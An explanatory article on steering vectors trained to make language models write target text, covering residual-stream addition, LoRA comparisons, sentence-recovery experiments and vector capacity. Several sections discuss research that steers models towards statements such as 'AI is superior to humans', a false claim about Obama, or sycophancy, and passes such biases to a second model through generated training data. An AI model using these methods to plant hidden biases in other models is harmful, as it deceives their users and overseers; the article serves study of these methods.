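# Steering vectors trained on target text to give a language model multi-word behavioural biases

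## Adding a vector to a language model's activations

A steering vector is a list of numbers that a researcher adds to a language model's activations while the model runs, to change the text it writes. Activations are the intermediate values that a neural network computes between its input and output. They differ from weights, which are set during training and stay the same for every input. Researchers find many steering vectors by comparing a model's activations on two contrasting sets of examples. Other steering vectors are trained. The researcher picks some text, such as the sentence "AI is superior to humans", and adjusts the vector until the model becomes more likely to write it. The target can be one word, a whole statement or a way of behaving, and it is far from obvious how much of this a single vector can encode.

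### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2025) uses the word "cat" as an example. A tokenizer replaces the word with an ID number, such as 1777, and a lookup table replaces the number with a long vector, called the embedding. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and the model converts the final vector into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. It then selects one token, such as "sleeps", and appends it to the text. The model writes a paragraph by repeating this process, and each selection depends on all the text before it.

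Each layer has two parts. Attention heads move information from earlier token positions to later ones, while the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Each part computes an output from the vector and adds it to the vector instead of overwriting it, so at any depth the vector equals the original embedding plus the output of every layer so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) called this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. The stream does no processing itself, but all the layers pass information to later layers through it. It may have hundreds of entries per token position in small models and tens of thousands in large ones.

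Anything added to the residual stream stays there unless a later layer removes it by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. Steering relies on additions persisting. At a chosen layer, the researcher replaces the stream h with h + αv, where v is the steering vector and the steering strength α is a number that scales it. The researcher can add the vector at one layer or across a range of layers, called the steering window, and at all token positions or only some.

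The added vector affects the model's output in two ways. It persists in the residual stream up to the final prediction, where it directly favours some tokens, and it changes the input to every later layer, which changes what those layers add to the stream. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) splits the effect on the model's final scores in the same way, into the added vector αv, which persists, and a remainder. Im and Li (2025) point out in *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* that steering also affects later tokens, because the model computes them from steered activations.

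The remainder is harder to understand. *What Drives Representation Steering?* (2026) examines it for vectors that control whether a model refuses requests. An attention head separately determines which earlier positions to draw on and what to copy from them. Freezing the choice of positions at every layer changed steering performance by only 8.83%, so these vectors worked mostly through what the heads copied. The content that a head picks up from the vector is the same for every prompt.

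A vector's effect also depends on the layer where it is added. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) studied vectors trained to improve mathematical reasoning and examined one added at the next-to-last layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. This vector changed the probabilities of particular tokens but not the attention pattern, and a vector trained at a point after the attention step matched its accuracy. A vector added this late acts almost like a list of favoured words. One added earlier has more layers in which to combine with the context, which any target longer than a word will need.

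Steering assumes that many features of text, such as sentiment or truthfulness, correspond to directions in the residual stream, and that moving further along a direction expresses more of the feature. If these directions had no meaning, adding a vector would be no better than adding noise. Braun separates a weak version of the assumption, that some features are approximately directions, from a strong version, that nearly all are. His review finds abundant evidence for the weak version, but he calls the strong version "almost certainly false" for transformer language models.

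### The probability of a phrase

Since a model writes one token at a time, the probability of a phrase is a product. For a response of L tokens y₁, …, y_L to a prompt x,

P(y | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_L | x, y₁, …, y_{L−1}).

*Subliminal Steering* (Morgulis and Hewitt, 2026) trained vectors to produce target statements such as "AI is superior to humans". As an invented example, assume that each word is one token and that an unsteered model gives the five words probabilities of 0.02, 0.4, 0.001, 0.6 and 0.05, each given the words before it. The probability of the whole statement is the product of these, 0.00000024, or about one in four million.

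If the target were the single word "AI", a vector that raised its probability from 0.02 to 0.9 would be enough. For the full five-word sentence, the same increase leaves a probability of about one in 93,000, because "superior" still has a probability of 0.001. Even if a vector raised all five words to 0.9, the model would produce the exact sentence only 59% of the time.

Another difficulty is that the same vector is added at every position, while the word it has to promote changes. To produce "AI is superior to humans", the model must favour "superior" after "AI is" and "humans" after "superior to". A vector that simply favoured "superior" would also favour it straight after "AI" and again after "superior". Only the preceding text distinguishes these positions, so the later layers have to combine it with the constant vector to produce the words in order. A fluent model already predicts "to"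 after "superior", so the hard part is producing the few words it would not otherwise predict.

Because whole-phrase probabilities are so small, Morgulis and Hewitt score statements by the probability per token, which is the geometric mean of the factors above (0.047 in the invented example). This makes phrases of different lengths comparable, but it can make a result look better than it is. Raising only the first word's probability to 0.9 lifts the per-token figure to 0.10, but the model would still almost never write the sentence.

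### Two ways of obtaining a vector

In *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, Turner, Thiergart and colleagues (2023) computed a vector from a single pair of prompts, "Love" and "Hate". They ran a model on each prompt, recorded the activations at the same layer, subtracted the "Hate" activations from the "Love" activations and scaled the difference. When they added the result to the model's activations on the prompt "I hate you because", the completion changed from an insult to "you are so beautiful and I want to be with you forever".

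With one pair, the difference also contains everything else that happens to separate the two prompts. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, therefore averaged over hundreds of pairs. Each pair repeats one multiple-choice question with two options, and only the last token differs: one copy ends with the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour, the other with the letter of the opposite answer. In symbols,

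v = (1/|D|) Σ [a(p, c₊) − a(p, c₋)],

where D is the set of questions, p a question, c₊ and c₋ the two answer letters, and a(·) the activation at the chosen layer at the position of the letter. Vectors of this kind are contrastive vectors. Panickssery and colleagues used between 290 and 1,000 pairs for each of seven behaviours, and computing a vector took less than five minutes on one graphics processor, since the method only runs the model forwards.

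Im and Li proved that, of all fixed vectors, this mean difference brings the negative activations closest on average, in squared distance, to their positive partners. It also outperformed three other methods on most of the behaviours they tested in multiple-choice form. But minimising that distance doesn't take into account what the model goes on to write. A contrastive vector makes a given sentence more likely only if the difference between the two sets of examples happens to push the model towards it.

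A likelihood-trained vector is instead optimised to make the target text more probable. Morgulis and Hewitt start from a vector near zero, freeze the model's weights, run the model on a set of prompts with the vector added, and measure how probable the target text is as a reply. Gradient descent then adjusts the vector's entries in small, repeated steps to raise that probability. The method needs only a target string and some prompts the string could answer ("What is your favorite animal?" for the target "owl"), with no counterexamples. However, each new vector requires a training run with backward passes through the network. Because training optimises only the probability of the target, the direction it finds isn't guaranteed to match a concept the model uses elsewhere.

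### Word, statement and behaviour

Researchers in this area use "bias" to mean several things, each of which needs different evidence. The simplest is a preference for a word or topic. Morgulis and Hewitt trained vectors for nine animals and measured the effect on later models by pick rate, the share of completions in which the animal appears among the first five tokens. Turner and colleagues built a vector for weddings and added it to GPT-2-XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. At the best layer, more than 90% of completions contained a wedding-related word, against about 2% without the vector, though this count doesn't measure what the completions said about weddings.

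To make a model assert a statement, a steering vector must do more than make the statement's words more frequent. For example, one of the eight statements in Morgulis and Hewitt's set is "Barack Obama is the CEO of Apple", so the vector must make the model express the false relation between Obama and Apple.

A behaviour has no fixed wording. Panickssery and colleagues made a vector for sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with the user, and added it to Llama 2 7B Chat, a seven-billion-parameter chat model. When a user said that people should eat dessert at every meal, the steered model called it a great idea. They had GPT-4 score answers to 50 open questions per behaviour on a scale up to 10. At a vector strength of 1, the score for preferring immediate rewards rose from 1.65 to 4.38 and the score for accepting correction from 2.82 to 4.70. Sycophancy rose only from 0.58 to 1.26, and refusal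 stayed at 4.62. Braun's work on contrastive vectors starts from this variation between behaviours, which also occurs between prompts.

The term multi-word bias covers both statements and behaviours, but success at one does not imply success at the other. A model could repeat "AI is superior to humans" when prompted and still give a balanced answer to a question that calls for different words. It could also favour AI in every answer without ever producing that sentence.

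### Run-time addition and changes to the weights

A steering vector affects a model only while it is being added to the activations, because adding it doesn't change the weights. Fine-tuning does change the weights, so its effects persist in every later run. It continues the model's training on new examples, usually by maximising the summed log-probabilities of the tokens in the desired responses.

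Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which for GPT-3 means 175 billion numbers for each new task. Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper form, low-rank adaptation, that has become a standard tool. LoRA leaves each original weight matrix W₀ frozen and trains a small addition to it, the product of two thin matrices B and A. For an input x the layer then computes

W₀x + BAx.

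If W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r limits how many independent directions BA can change the output in. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could suffice in GPT-3, where the full rank was 12,288. After training, a user can add BA to W₀ so that the model runs at its normal speed, and later subtract it to recover the original weights.

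A LoRA update can thus be removed, and a steering vector can be made permanent. *Why Steering Works* (2026) shows that adding a vector is equivalent to changing a layer's bias term, a constant that the layer adds regardless of its input ("bias" here is unrelated to behavioural bias). The deeper difference is that the LoRA term BAx varies with the input x, while a steering vector adds the same αv for every prompt. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) accordingly describes an activation update as a rank-1 LoRA update restricted to a single direction.

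A steering vector is less flexible than fine-tuning but can generalise better. Panickssery and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B Chat on the multiple-choice questions they had used to compute their vectors. The fine-tuned models exceeded 90% accuracy on most of the held-out questions, but training for sycophancy lowered the score on open questions from 0.58 to zero, whereas the vector had raised it. The comparison is tentative because they did not try to optimise the fine-tuning settings.

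Morgulis and Hewitt combine the two kinds of change. They steer one model with a vector, fine-tune a second model on text that the first one generated, and ask whether the second model's activations have moved in the vector's direction. To answer this they use cosine similarity, which measures how closely two vectors u and v point the same way:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|).

The numerator is the sum of the entry-by-entry products of the two vectors, and the denominator is the product of their lengths. A value of 1 means the vectors point in the same direction, 0 means they are at right angles, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. The vectors' lengths don't affect the value, so it is 1 for (3, 4) and (6, 8), and doubling the steering strength doesn't change it.

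Two random directions in 1,600 dimensions, the width of GPT-2-XL's residual stream, almost always have a cosine similarity within 0.1 of zero, so even 0.3 is far above what chance would produce. However, real activations are not random, and two unrelated vectors from the same model may share a component that raises their similarity. A control, such as a vector trained on data from an unsteered model, is therefore a safer baseline than zero.

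## How the vector is trained on target text and where it is added

Training a steering vector on target text is like ordinary language-model training, except that only the vector's entries change. In *Extracting Latent Steering Vectors from Pretrained Language Models*, Subramani, Suresh and Peters (2022) trained one vector per sentence to make GPT-2, a small model, write that sentence without a prompt. Morgulis and Hewitt apply the same idea to chat models of roughly three to eight billion parameters, but use a set of prompts.

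### The objective

Let y be the target text, with L tokens, and let E be the set of prompts. At every token position s, and in every layer ℓ of the steering window, the method replaces the residual stream

h(s, ℓ) with h(s, ℓ) + αv.

It then measures how improbable the target has become:

Loss(v) = −(1/|E|) Σₑ (1/L) Σₜ log p(yₜ | e, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁; αv).

The inner sum runs over the target's tokens and the outer sum over the prompts e in E. If the model were certain to write the target, the loss would be zero. With a single prompt, exp(−Loss) is the per-token probability, so the invented probabilities given earlier for "AI is superior to humans" give a loss of 3.05.

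Of the five words, "superior", with a probability of 0.001, accounts for 45% of that figure, and "to", with a probability of 0.6, accounts for 3%. Less probable words also have more influence on how the vector changes in training. If a word has probability p, a small increase in its score lowers its part of the loss at a rate of 1 − p, which is 0.999 for "superior" and 0.4 for "to". Gradient descent therefore changes the vector mainly to raise the probability of words that the model would not otherwise write.

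Each factor in the loss is conditioned on the correct earlier words of the target, so one run of the model over the prompt and target together gives all the probabilities. This makes training fast, but training never covers cases where the model has just written a wrong word and has to return to the target.

Morgulis and Hewitt train the vector on the same prompts that they use to measure the bias in other models. A high probability for the target text on those prompts shows that the optimisation succeeded, but it is weak evidence about how the steered model responds to other prompts.

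### The training loop

The procedure is short enough to write out in full:

1. Freeze the model's weights and fill v with small random numbers.
2. Run the model on each prompt followed by the target text, adding αv at every token position in every layer of the window.
3. Read off the probability of each target token and compute the loss.
4. Work backwards through the network to find how the loss changes with each entry of v.
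5. Move v a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, then return to step 2.

Morgulis and Hewitt draw the vector's starting entries from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01, hold α at 1 and repeat the loop 100 times. They use Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each entry, with a learning rate of 0.01. They add the same vector at all layers except the first and last few.

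Adam usually changes each entry of the vector by at most about the learning rate per step, so with these settings an entry changes by roughly 1 at most over 100 steps. In a model whose residual stream has 3,584 entries, the random starting vector has a length of about 0.6, which is small compared with the length of about 60 that training would add if every entry moved by 1.

Where the vector is added seems to matter more than the details of the optimiser. Subramani and colleagues ran up to 500 steps of Adam and found that their results varied little with how they initialised the vector or lowered the learning rate. Only the choice of layer and token positions changed the results significantly.

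Hu, Koyejo and Potts (2026), an independent group, also reused the procedure in *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization*. They trained vectors on 50 demonstrations in which the model names the target animal when asked about its favourite animal. They used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and left out the first two and last two layers. Their targets were animal names, so this reuse doesn't test longer phrases.

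Because the same v enters the network at many places, its gradient is a sum over all of them:

∂Loss/∂v = α Σ ∂Loss/∂h(s, ℓ), summed over all steered positions s and layers ℓ.

If a change to v makes "superior" more likely at one position and "is" less likely by an equal amount at another, the effects cancel and v doesn't move in that direction. Training therefore only finds directions that make the phrase as a whole more likely.

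### How many numbers the training sets

Morgulis and Hewitt steer four models, including Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The 7B model has 28 layers (*Qwen2.5 Technical Report*, 2024) and a residual stream with a width of 3,584 (*Reviser*, 2026). A single shared vector therefore has only 3,584 trained numbers, whether it is added at one layer or at twenty.

The natural comparison is LoRA, since Morgulis and Hewitt use rank-8 LoRA on all attention and MLP matrices when they fine-tune a second model. A rank-8 update to a matrix with d rows and k columns trains 8 × (d + k) numbers. Each layer of Qwen2.5-7B has seven such matrices:

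- the query and output matrices of the attention step, 3,584 by 3,584, need 57,344 numbers each;
- the key and value matrices, 512 by 3,584, need 32,768 each;
- the three MLP matrices, which convert between widths of 3,584 and 18,944, need 180,224 each.

That comes to 720,896 numbers per layer. The table lists the total alongside the alternatives, and the model's full size comes from *Positions Are Not Facts* (2026).

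| What the researcher trains in Qwen2.5-7B | Trained numbers |
|---|---|
| One vector shared by all steered layers | 3,584 |
| A separate vector for each of the 28 layers | 100,352 |
| Rank-8 LoRA on all seven matrices per layer | 20,185,088 |
| All weights | about 7.62 billion |

The LoRA update has 5,632 times as many trained numbers as the shared vector. Even the shared vector's 3,584 numbers may be more than some behaviours need. *What Drives Representation Steering?* reports that vectors controlling refusal kept most of their performance when up to 85–96% of their entries were removed.

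A vector has so few numbers that it can add little computation of its own. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* reports that researchers widely regard steering vectors as amplifiers of computations the model already performs. On this view, the frozen weights perform most of the computation that produces a sentence, and the vector selects which sentence they produce.

### Why one constant vector can produce words in order

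Whether the model can turn a constant vector into a different word at each position depends on how much computation follows the addition.

Consider first a vector added just before the output matrix, the last step of the model. As Braun writes it, the model multiplies its final vector u by an output matrix W to get a score for each token, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by their total. With the steering vector added at position t, the scores are

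W(uₜ + αv) = Wuₜ + αWv.

The second term contains no t, so it adds the same list of offsets to the scores at every position. Write o = Wv for the offsets at a strength of 1. Then for any two words a and b,

p′(a) / p′(b) = [p(a) / p(b)] × exp(α(oₐ − o_b)),

where p is the unsteered probability and p′ the steered one. If the vector makes "superior" ten times likelier relative to "is" after "AI is", it does the same after "AI", where "is" should come next. Real models also rescale the final vector before the output matrix. The rescaling varies the size of the offsets from position to position, but the vector still favours the same words everywhere.

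Softmax makes the effect of a constant logit offset depend somewhat on context. Adding 2 to a word's logit multiplies its odds by 7.4. This raises a probability of 0.3 to 0.76 but leaves a probability of 0.00001 below 0.0001, so the offset changes the output mainly where the word was already plausible.

*Small Vectors, Big Effects* found this pattern in a last-layer vector for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, trained by reinforcement learning to improve mathematical reasoning. The vector pointed most closely towards the token "To". It was present at every position but raised the probability of "To" mainly at the first generated token. Appending "To" to each prompt recovered about 75% of the vector's accuracy gain. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the corresponding token was "Step". When the model always chose its most probable token, appending "Step" worked better than the vector, plausibly because the vector also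 disturbed later positions.

A late vector therefore needs the model to supply the word order. In "AI is superior to humans", let D be the score of "AI" minus the score of "humans". The vector changes D by the same amount c at every position. To put "AI" ahead at the first position and "humans" ahead at the last, it needs

D(first) + c > 0 and D(last) + c < 0,

which is possible only if D(first) was already greater than D(last). The same condition applies to every pair of different words in the target. A fluent model may meet it for a predictable sentence, but an unusual one gives it more chances to fail. Training cannot get round this. If the vector could set every word's offset freely, the loss would be lowest when each word's average probability over the target equalled its share of the target's words. That is a match of word counts, and it ignores their order.

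A toy model with invented numbers shows the effect of adding the vector earlier. Its only words are "AI", "is" and "superior". Without steering, each word has a score of 0 and a probability of 1/3 at every position, so the target "AI is superior" has a probability of 1/27, or 3.7%. A late vector produces the same three probabilities at every position. Because they must sum to 1, their product cannot exceed 1/27, so no late vector can make the target more likely than it is without steering.

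Now suppose that the model has one more layer after the point of addition. The residual stream carries three markers for the words so far: one equals 1 at the start of the text, one equals 1 just after "AI", and one equals 1 just after "is". Each is 0 everywhere else. The steering vector adds a number s to the stream at every position. The extra layer has one unit per marker, and each unit computes

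max(0, s + m − 1),

where m is its marker. The layer multiplies the result by 4 and adds it to the score of the word that should follow. Without steering, s is 0 and every unit outputs 0. With s = 1, the unit whose marker is present outputs 1 and the other two still output 0. The table gives the probability of the correct word at each step. For comparison, it includes a late vector that adds 4 to the score of "superior".

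| Words so far | Correct next word | No vector | Late vector | Vector before the extra layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (none) | AI | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| AI | is | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.96 |
| AI is | superior | 0.33 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Probability of the whole phrase | | 0.037 | 0.0003 | 0.90 |

In the last column, the vector is the same in every row and only the markers differ. The toy layer was built for the single phrase "AI is superior to humans", which makes the task far too easy. A real model has many units that respond to combinations of context and content, rather than a layer dedicated to this phrase, and gradient descent has to find a vector that activates a useful set of them.

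Without the cut-off at zero, the units would compute s + m − 1, and the vector would again add the same amount at every position. The same is true of any linear function F, because F(h + αv) − F(h) = αF(v), which doesn't depend on h. Attention adds little variation of its own when the vector is present everywhere, because a head's weights over positions sum to one. Normalisation aside, the head copies the same amount of the vector whichever positions it attends to. If the attention pattern stays fixed, the variation between positions must come mostly from the nonlinear step inside the MLPs.

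Experiments by Subramani and colleagues support this account. When they added the vector just before GPT-2's last MLP, the model's output scored 86.04 out of 100 for overlap with the target sentence, but when they added it just after that MLP, the score was 6.29. A single nonlinear step therefore accounted for most of the overlap, presumably because the residual stream at that depth already carries a detailed summary of the words so far.

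### One layer or a band of layers

When steering at a single layer, the choice of layer matters. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* trained a separate vector at each layer of Qwen2.5-Math-7B and measured average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks. Accuracy was 14.3% without a vector, about 40% with a vector at the best layer, and 29.4% with one at the last layer. Vectors at layers 23 and 24, near the top, reached 21%, although neighbouring layers did much better. The cause was the normalisation step at the start of layer 25, and inserting a vector right after that step largely restored the accuracy. These vectors were trained with a reward for correct answers, so the best layers for vectors trained on target text may differ.

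Steering all layers at once avoids having to choose one. With a different vector at each layer, the same model reached 42.9%, close to the 43.8% from full fine-tuning. The vectors can also specialise by layer. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation* (2025), the vectors trained for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct aligned with programming terms at layer 2, words about checking steps at layer 17, and connectives such as "because" and "therefore" at layer 30.

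Morgulis and Hewitt's shared vector cannot vary between layers. This is probably a disadvantage, because the vector has to compromise between the different directions that work best at each layer. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* followed the shift caused by an early vector through the network and found it nearly at right angles to the vectors trained for much later layers. But sharing one vector reduces the bias to a single direction, which Morgulis and Hewitt can then look for in other models.

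Steering strengths for a vector added over a band of layers are not comparable with those for a vector added at a single layer. Additions to the residual stream persist, so adding αv at each of 24 successive layers leaves 24αv in the stream by the end of the band, on top of whatever the layers computed in response. With the same vector, an α of 1 is therefore a much larger intervention over a band than at a single layer.

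The constant-offset problem is a good reason to leave out the last layers. Subramani and colleagues recovered sentences poorly when they added the vector to the embeddings, at the start of the network. They suspect that embeddings hold only low-level information about each word.

### Every position or only some

Morgulis and Hewitt add the vector at every token position, including those in the prompt. Subramani and colleagues tested adding it only at the first position, which worked almost as well in the middle layers. This is possible because attention heads at later positions can attend to the first one and carry its altered content forward. Since the later positions receive no constant addition, the vector affects them only through what the heads retrieve, which can vary as the text grows.

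A vector added closer to the top of the network has fewer attention steps left through which to affect other positions. After the last attention step, it can change only the prediction at the position where it is added, so adding it to the beginning of a prompt would have no effect on the reply. Restricting a vector to some positions, such as those of the prompt, therefore makes sense only if enough layers remain above it.

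### Strength

During training, α is redundant because the model receives only the product αv, so doubling α and halving v gives exactly the same output. Fixing α at 1, as Morgulis and Hewitt do, therefore doesn't limit training, which can still determine the vector's length. Afterwards, they can change α to scale the vector without training again.

Morgulis and Hewitt need to control the vector's strength, α, because the loss rewards only the target text on the training prompts and does not measure how the model performs other tasks with the vector added. They use the steered model to generate lists of random numbers, and the strength that best fits the training prompts may not suit that task. They therefore choose the largest α at which the completions remain consistent with the task. Hu, Koyejo and Potts likewise raise the strength as far as they can while the number lists stay well formed.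 In both cases the right strength depends on the task as well as the vector, so they have to find it by trying a range of values.

The vector's effect need not be proportional to its strength. In the toy model, halving the strength cuts the probability of the whole phrase from 90% to 49%, but doubling it leaves the probability at 90%, because all three units are then active at every position and the extra strength raises the three scores equally.

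Morgulis and Hewitt report that at high α the model reliably repeats the target phrase whatever the prompt, though they give neither a threshold nor a success rate. If the vector only added a constant offset to each word's score, high strength would make the model repeat the single word with the largest offset, such as "superior superior superior". Repeating a whole phrase requires different words to score highest at different positions, so the later layers must still be combining the vector with the preceding text.

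That can only hold up to a point. Many layers rescale their input before using it, so as α grows, v makes up more of the rescaled input and the words so far make up less. At an extreme strength, the positions would become indistinguishable and the order of the words would be lost. In a later experiment with vectors recovered from generated data, Morgulis and Hewitt found that too high a strength made the output incoherent. Theory offers little help in predicting where this happens. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* notes that few theoretical accounts describe how a vector's effects change with α, and its own analysis covers contrastive vectors.

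## Recovering an exact sentence from one vector

A strict test of a trained vector is whether it can make a model write a chosen sentence word for word without a prompt. In *Can Unconditional Language Models Recover Arbitrary Sentences?*, Subramani, Bowman and Cho (2019) ran this test on LSTMs, older language models that process text one token at a time and update an internal state as they go. They froze each model, trained one vector per sentence and added it to the internal state at every step. In their largest model, vectors of 4,096 numbers each, the same size as the internal state, recovered nearly all of 100 news sentences.

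Three years later, Subramani and colleagues ran the first full test on a pretrained transformer. They used the smallest GPT-2, which has 117 million parameters, 12 layers and a 768-dimensional residual stream. The model is tiny by current standards, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but the experiment is still informative because it varied the layer, the size of the vector and the kind of text separately.

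### The test and its score

Subramani and colleagues took sentences from film dialogue, classic books, news and Wikipedia. They sorted each source's sentences into eight bins by length, from 5–10 words up to 40–128, and drew eight from each bin, for 64 per source. To test each sentence's vector, they gave the model only a start-of-sentence marker and generated text with the vector added, always taking the most probable next token (greedy decoding). Generation stopped when the model produced an end marker or reached 1,024 tokens.

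During generation, unlike in training, the model continues from its own output, so one wrong word changes the context for every word after it. In the LSTM experiments, Subramani, Bowman and Cho found that models rarely wrote any correct words after the first mistake.

The score was BLEU-4, a measure from machine translation that gives partial credit for matching runs of words. For each n from 1 to 4, let pₙ be the share of n-word runs in the output that also occur in the target. Then

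BLEU-4 = 100 × B × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where B is 1 unless the output is shorter than the target, which lowers it. Suppose the target is "AI is superior to humans" and the model writes "AI is superior to people". The four shares are 4/5, 3/4, 2/3 and 1/2, and the score is 67. "AI is inferior to humans" also has just one wrong word, but none of its three-word runs match. Its score would be zero, except that Subramani and colleagues used a smoothed version that replaces zeros with small values.

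BLEU measures wording, not meaning. An average of 100 means the model reproduced every sentence exactly. An average of 83 could come from many perfect sentences and a few failures, or from small errors throughout.

### The layers where recovery works

The table gives the average scores over all four sources. A dash marks a combination without a reported score.

| Location of the vector | Every position | First position only |
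|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 33.99 | – |
| Layer 6, after attention | 100 | 99.80 |
| Layer 7, after the MLP | 100 | 99.25 |
| All layers | 100 | 91.72 |
| Just before the output matrix | 6.72 | – |

When Subramani and colleagues tested each layer with the vector at every position, the score stayed above 95 from the first layer's MLP to the MLP of the second-to-last layer. Recovery failed only at the two ends of the network. They suggest that the middle layers hold such rich features that a small change there is enough to produce a sentence, but the range that worked was much wider than the middle layers.

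Steering probably fails at the two ends of the network for different reasons. Near the output, a constant vector favours the same words at every position, as shown in the previous section. Near the input, almost the whole network can still process the vector, so the failure cannot be due to too little computation. The score was 33.25 just before the first MLP and 97.68 just after it. Adding the vector both at the embeddings and before the output matrix gave 83.27, far more than adding it at either place alone, which neither explanation predicts.

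A difference in learning rate doesn't seem to explain the failures, although the rate was 0.01 for the embeddings and the output matrix and 1 for the individual layers. At a rate of 1, a vector added after the first attention step scored about the same as one at the embeddings, and one added after the last MLP scored about the same as one at the output matrix. Morgulis and Hewitt's later choice to skip the first and last few layers fits this pattern.

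### What the vector stores and what the model supplies

To test whether the vector stores the whole sentence and the model only outputs it, Subramani and colleagues compared the 64 book sentences with shuffled versions of them and with random token sequences of the same lengths. The model recovered the real sentences best, then the shuffled ones, then the random tokens. The random tokens fell even further behind when the vector was only at the first position.

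They concluded that the vectors don't simply store the text and that recovery also depends on the language model. The second claim is well supported, but the results don't rule out storage. A fluent model already predicts much of a real sentence, so even a vector that only stored the missing information would have less to store for a real sentence than for a random one.

The size of the vector also matters. Subramani and colleagues trained shorter vectors and used a fixed random matrix to expand them to 768 entries:

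| Trained numbers | 192 | 384 | 576 | 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 43.43 | 83.29 | 93.93 | 100 |

Short sentences could be recovered at all four vector sizes, while the smaller vectors reduced recovery most for long sentences. At 16 bits per number, the full vector takes up 1,536 bytes, more than the roughly 900 bytes needed to store a 128-word sentence as plain text.

For 63 of the 64 book sentences, all eight random starts led to a vector that reproduced the sentence exactly, so recovery did not depend on a lucky start. The eight vectors for a sentence lay close together, and their average still scored 99.4.

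The vectors also carried some meaning. Subramani and colleagues subtracted the average vector of 100 negative Yelp reviews from the average vector of 100 positive ones. Adding this difference to the vector for "the desserts were very bland." didn't change the output at a strength of 1, but at 1.5 "bland" became "tasty". Subtracting it from the vector for "the taste is excellent!" produced repetitions of "bitter taste" at 1.5 and "the taste is unpleasant." at 2.

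Moving away from a trained vector can produce a related sentence, at least in some directions, but most of the surrounding space did not produce full sentences. Of 24 random vectors drawn with the same mean and spread as 4,000 trained ones, only five did, and the rest produced single tokens or short phrases.

### Vectors placed in the prompt

Instead of adding a vector to the activations, a researcher can place it in the prompt, as though it were the embedding of an extra word. The other tokens then read it through attention, and their own embeddings stay as they were. Subramani and colleagues tried this on the book sentences with up to 50 trained vectors:

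| Prompt vectors | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU-4 | 81.7 | 94.3 | 98.7 | 98.6 | 98.5 |

Fifty prompt vectors, with 38,400 trained numbers in total, did slightly worse than a single vector of 768 numbers added in the middle of the network. The added vector's advantage depends on where it is added. A single vector added to the embeddings did much worse than a single prompt vector, although both enter at the bottom of the network. This is plausibly because the added vector shifts the embedding of every word and makes the words harder to tell apart, while the prompt vector occupies a separate position.

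### How many tokens one vector can produce

Later researchers used prompt vectors to measure how much text one vector can make a larger model reproduce. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, trained one input embedding per text and kept the model frozen. They counted a length as reproducible if the model predicted at least 99% of the tokens correctly. Four of their models show the range:

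| Model | Numbers in the vector | Tokens of book text | Tokens of random words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 768 | 80 | 65 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2,048 | 160 | 139 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 2,048 | 512 | 316 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4,096 | 1,568 | 792 |

The size of the vector sets an upper limit. A vector of d numbers with b bits each holds at most d × b bits, and a token from a vocabulary of V tokens can carry up to log₂V bits. The number of tokens L whose content the vector can fully determine is therefore bounded by

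L ≤ (d × b) / log₂V.

For Llama-3.1-8B, with 16-bit numbers and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, the bound is about 3,860 tokens. Kuratov and colleagues found that the model predicted an average of 1,094 more tokens correctly with the vector than without it, which is 28% of the bound. The amount of text recovered also depends on the model. Llama-3.2-1B reproduced about three times as much book text as Pythia-1.4B from a vector of the same size.

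A vector's capacity varies less between kinds of text when measured in bits rather than tokens. Kuratov and colleagues calculated how much the vector reduced the model's total uncertainty about a text. For Llama-3.1-8B, the reduction was about 4,870 bits for books, 4,770 for fan fiction published after the model's release and 4,540 for random words. The vector supplied a similar amount of information each time, and predictable text needed less of it per token. This would also explain why GPT-2 recovered real sentences better than shuffled ones, even if the vectors encoded nothing about grammar. In the Pythia models, however, the reduction was larger for random words than for books.

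The figure of 1,568 tokens needs correcting because Kuratov and colleagues measured accuracy with the correct preceding text supplied at each step, so an early mistake could not affect later predictions. In *Progressive Cramming*, Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) let the model write on its own. In one set of runs, Llama-3.1-8B scored 99.1% with the correct text supplied but only 0.4% without it, because the few errors always included the first two tokens.

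Tarasov and colleagues then extended the target one token at a time until training could no longer make the reproduction perfect. By this stricter standard, Llama-3.1-8B reproduced an average of 1,438 tokens from a single vector, with a standard deviation of 380 between texts. Another run averaged 1,064. The original estimate was therefore of the right order of magnitude, but the model could not reliably write a text of that length unaided.

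Capacity also depends on depth. Tarasov and colleagues kept only the first few layers of Qwen3-8B and briefly fine-tuned them to repair the damage. One vector then held 119 tokens with one layer, 180 with two, 304 with four and 625 with eight, compared with 774 in the full 36-layer model. This fits the earlier argument that later layers have to turn a constant vector into different words. Tarasov and colleagues say the trend holds in every model family, but SmolLM2-1.7B held 455 tokens with eight layers and only 335 with all 24.

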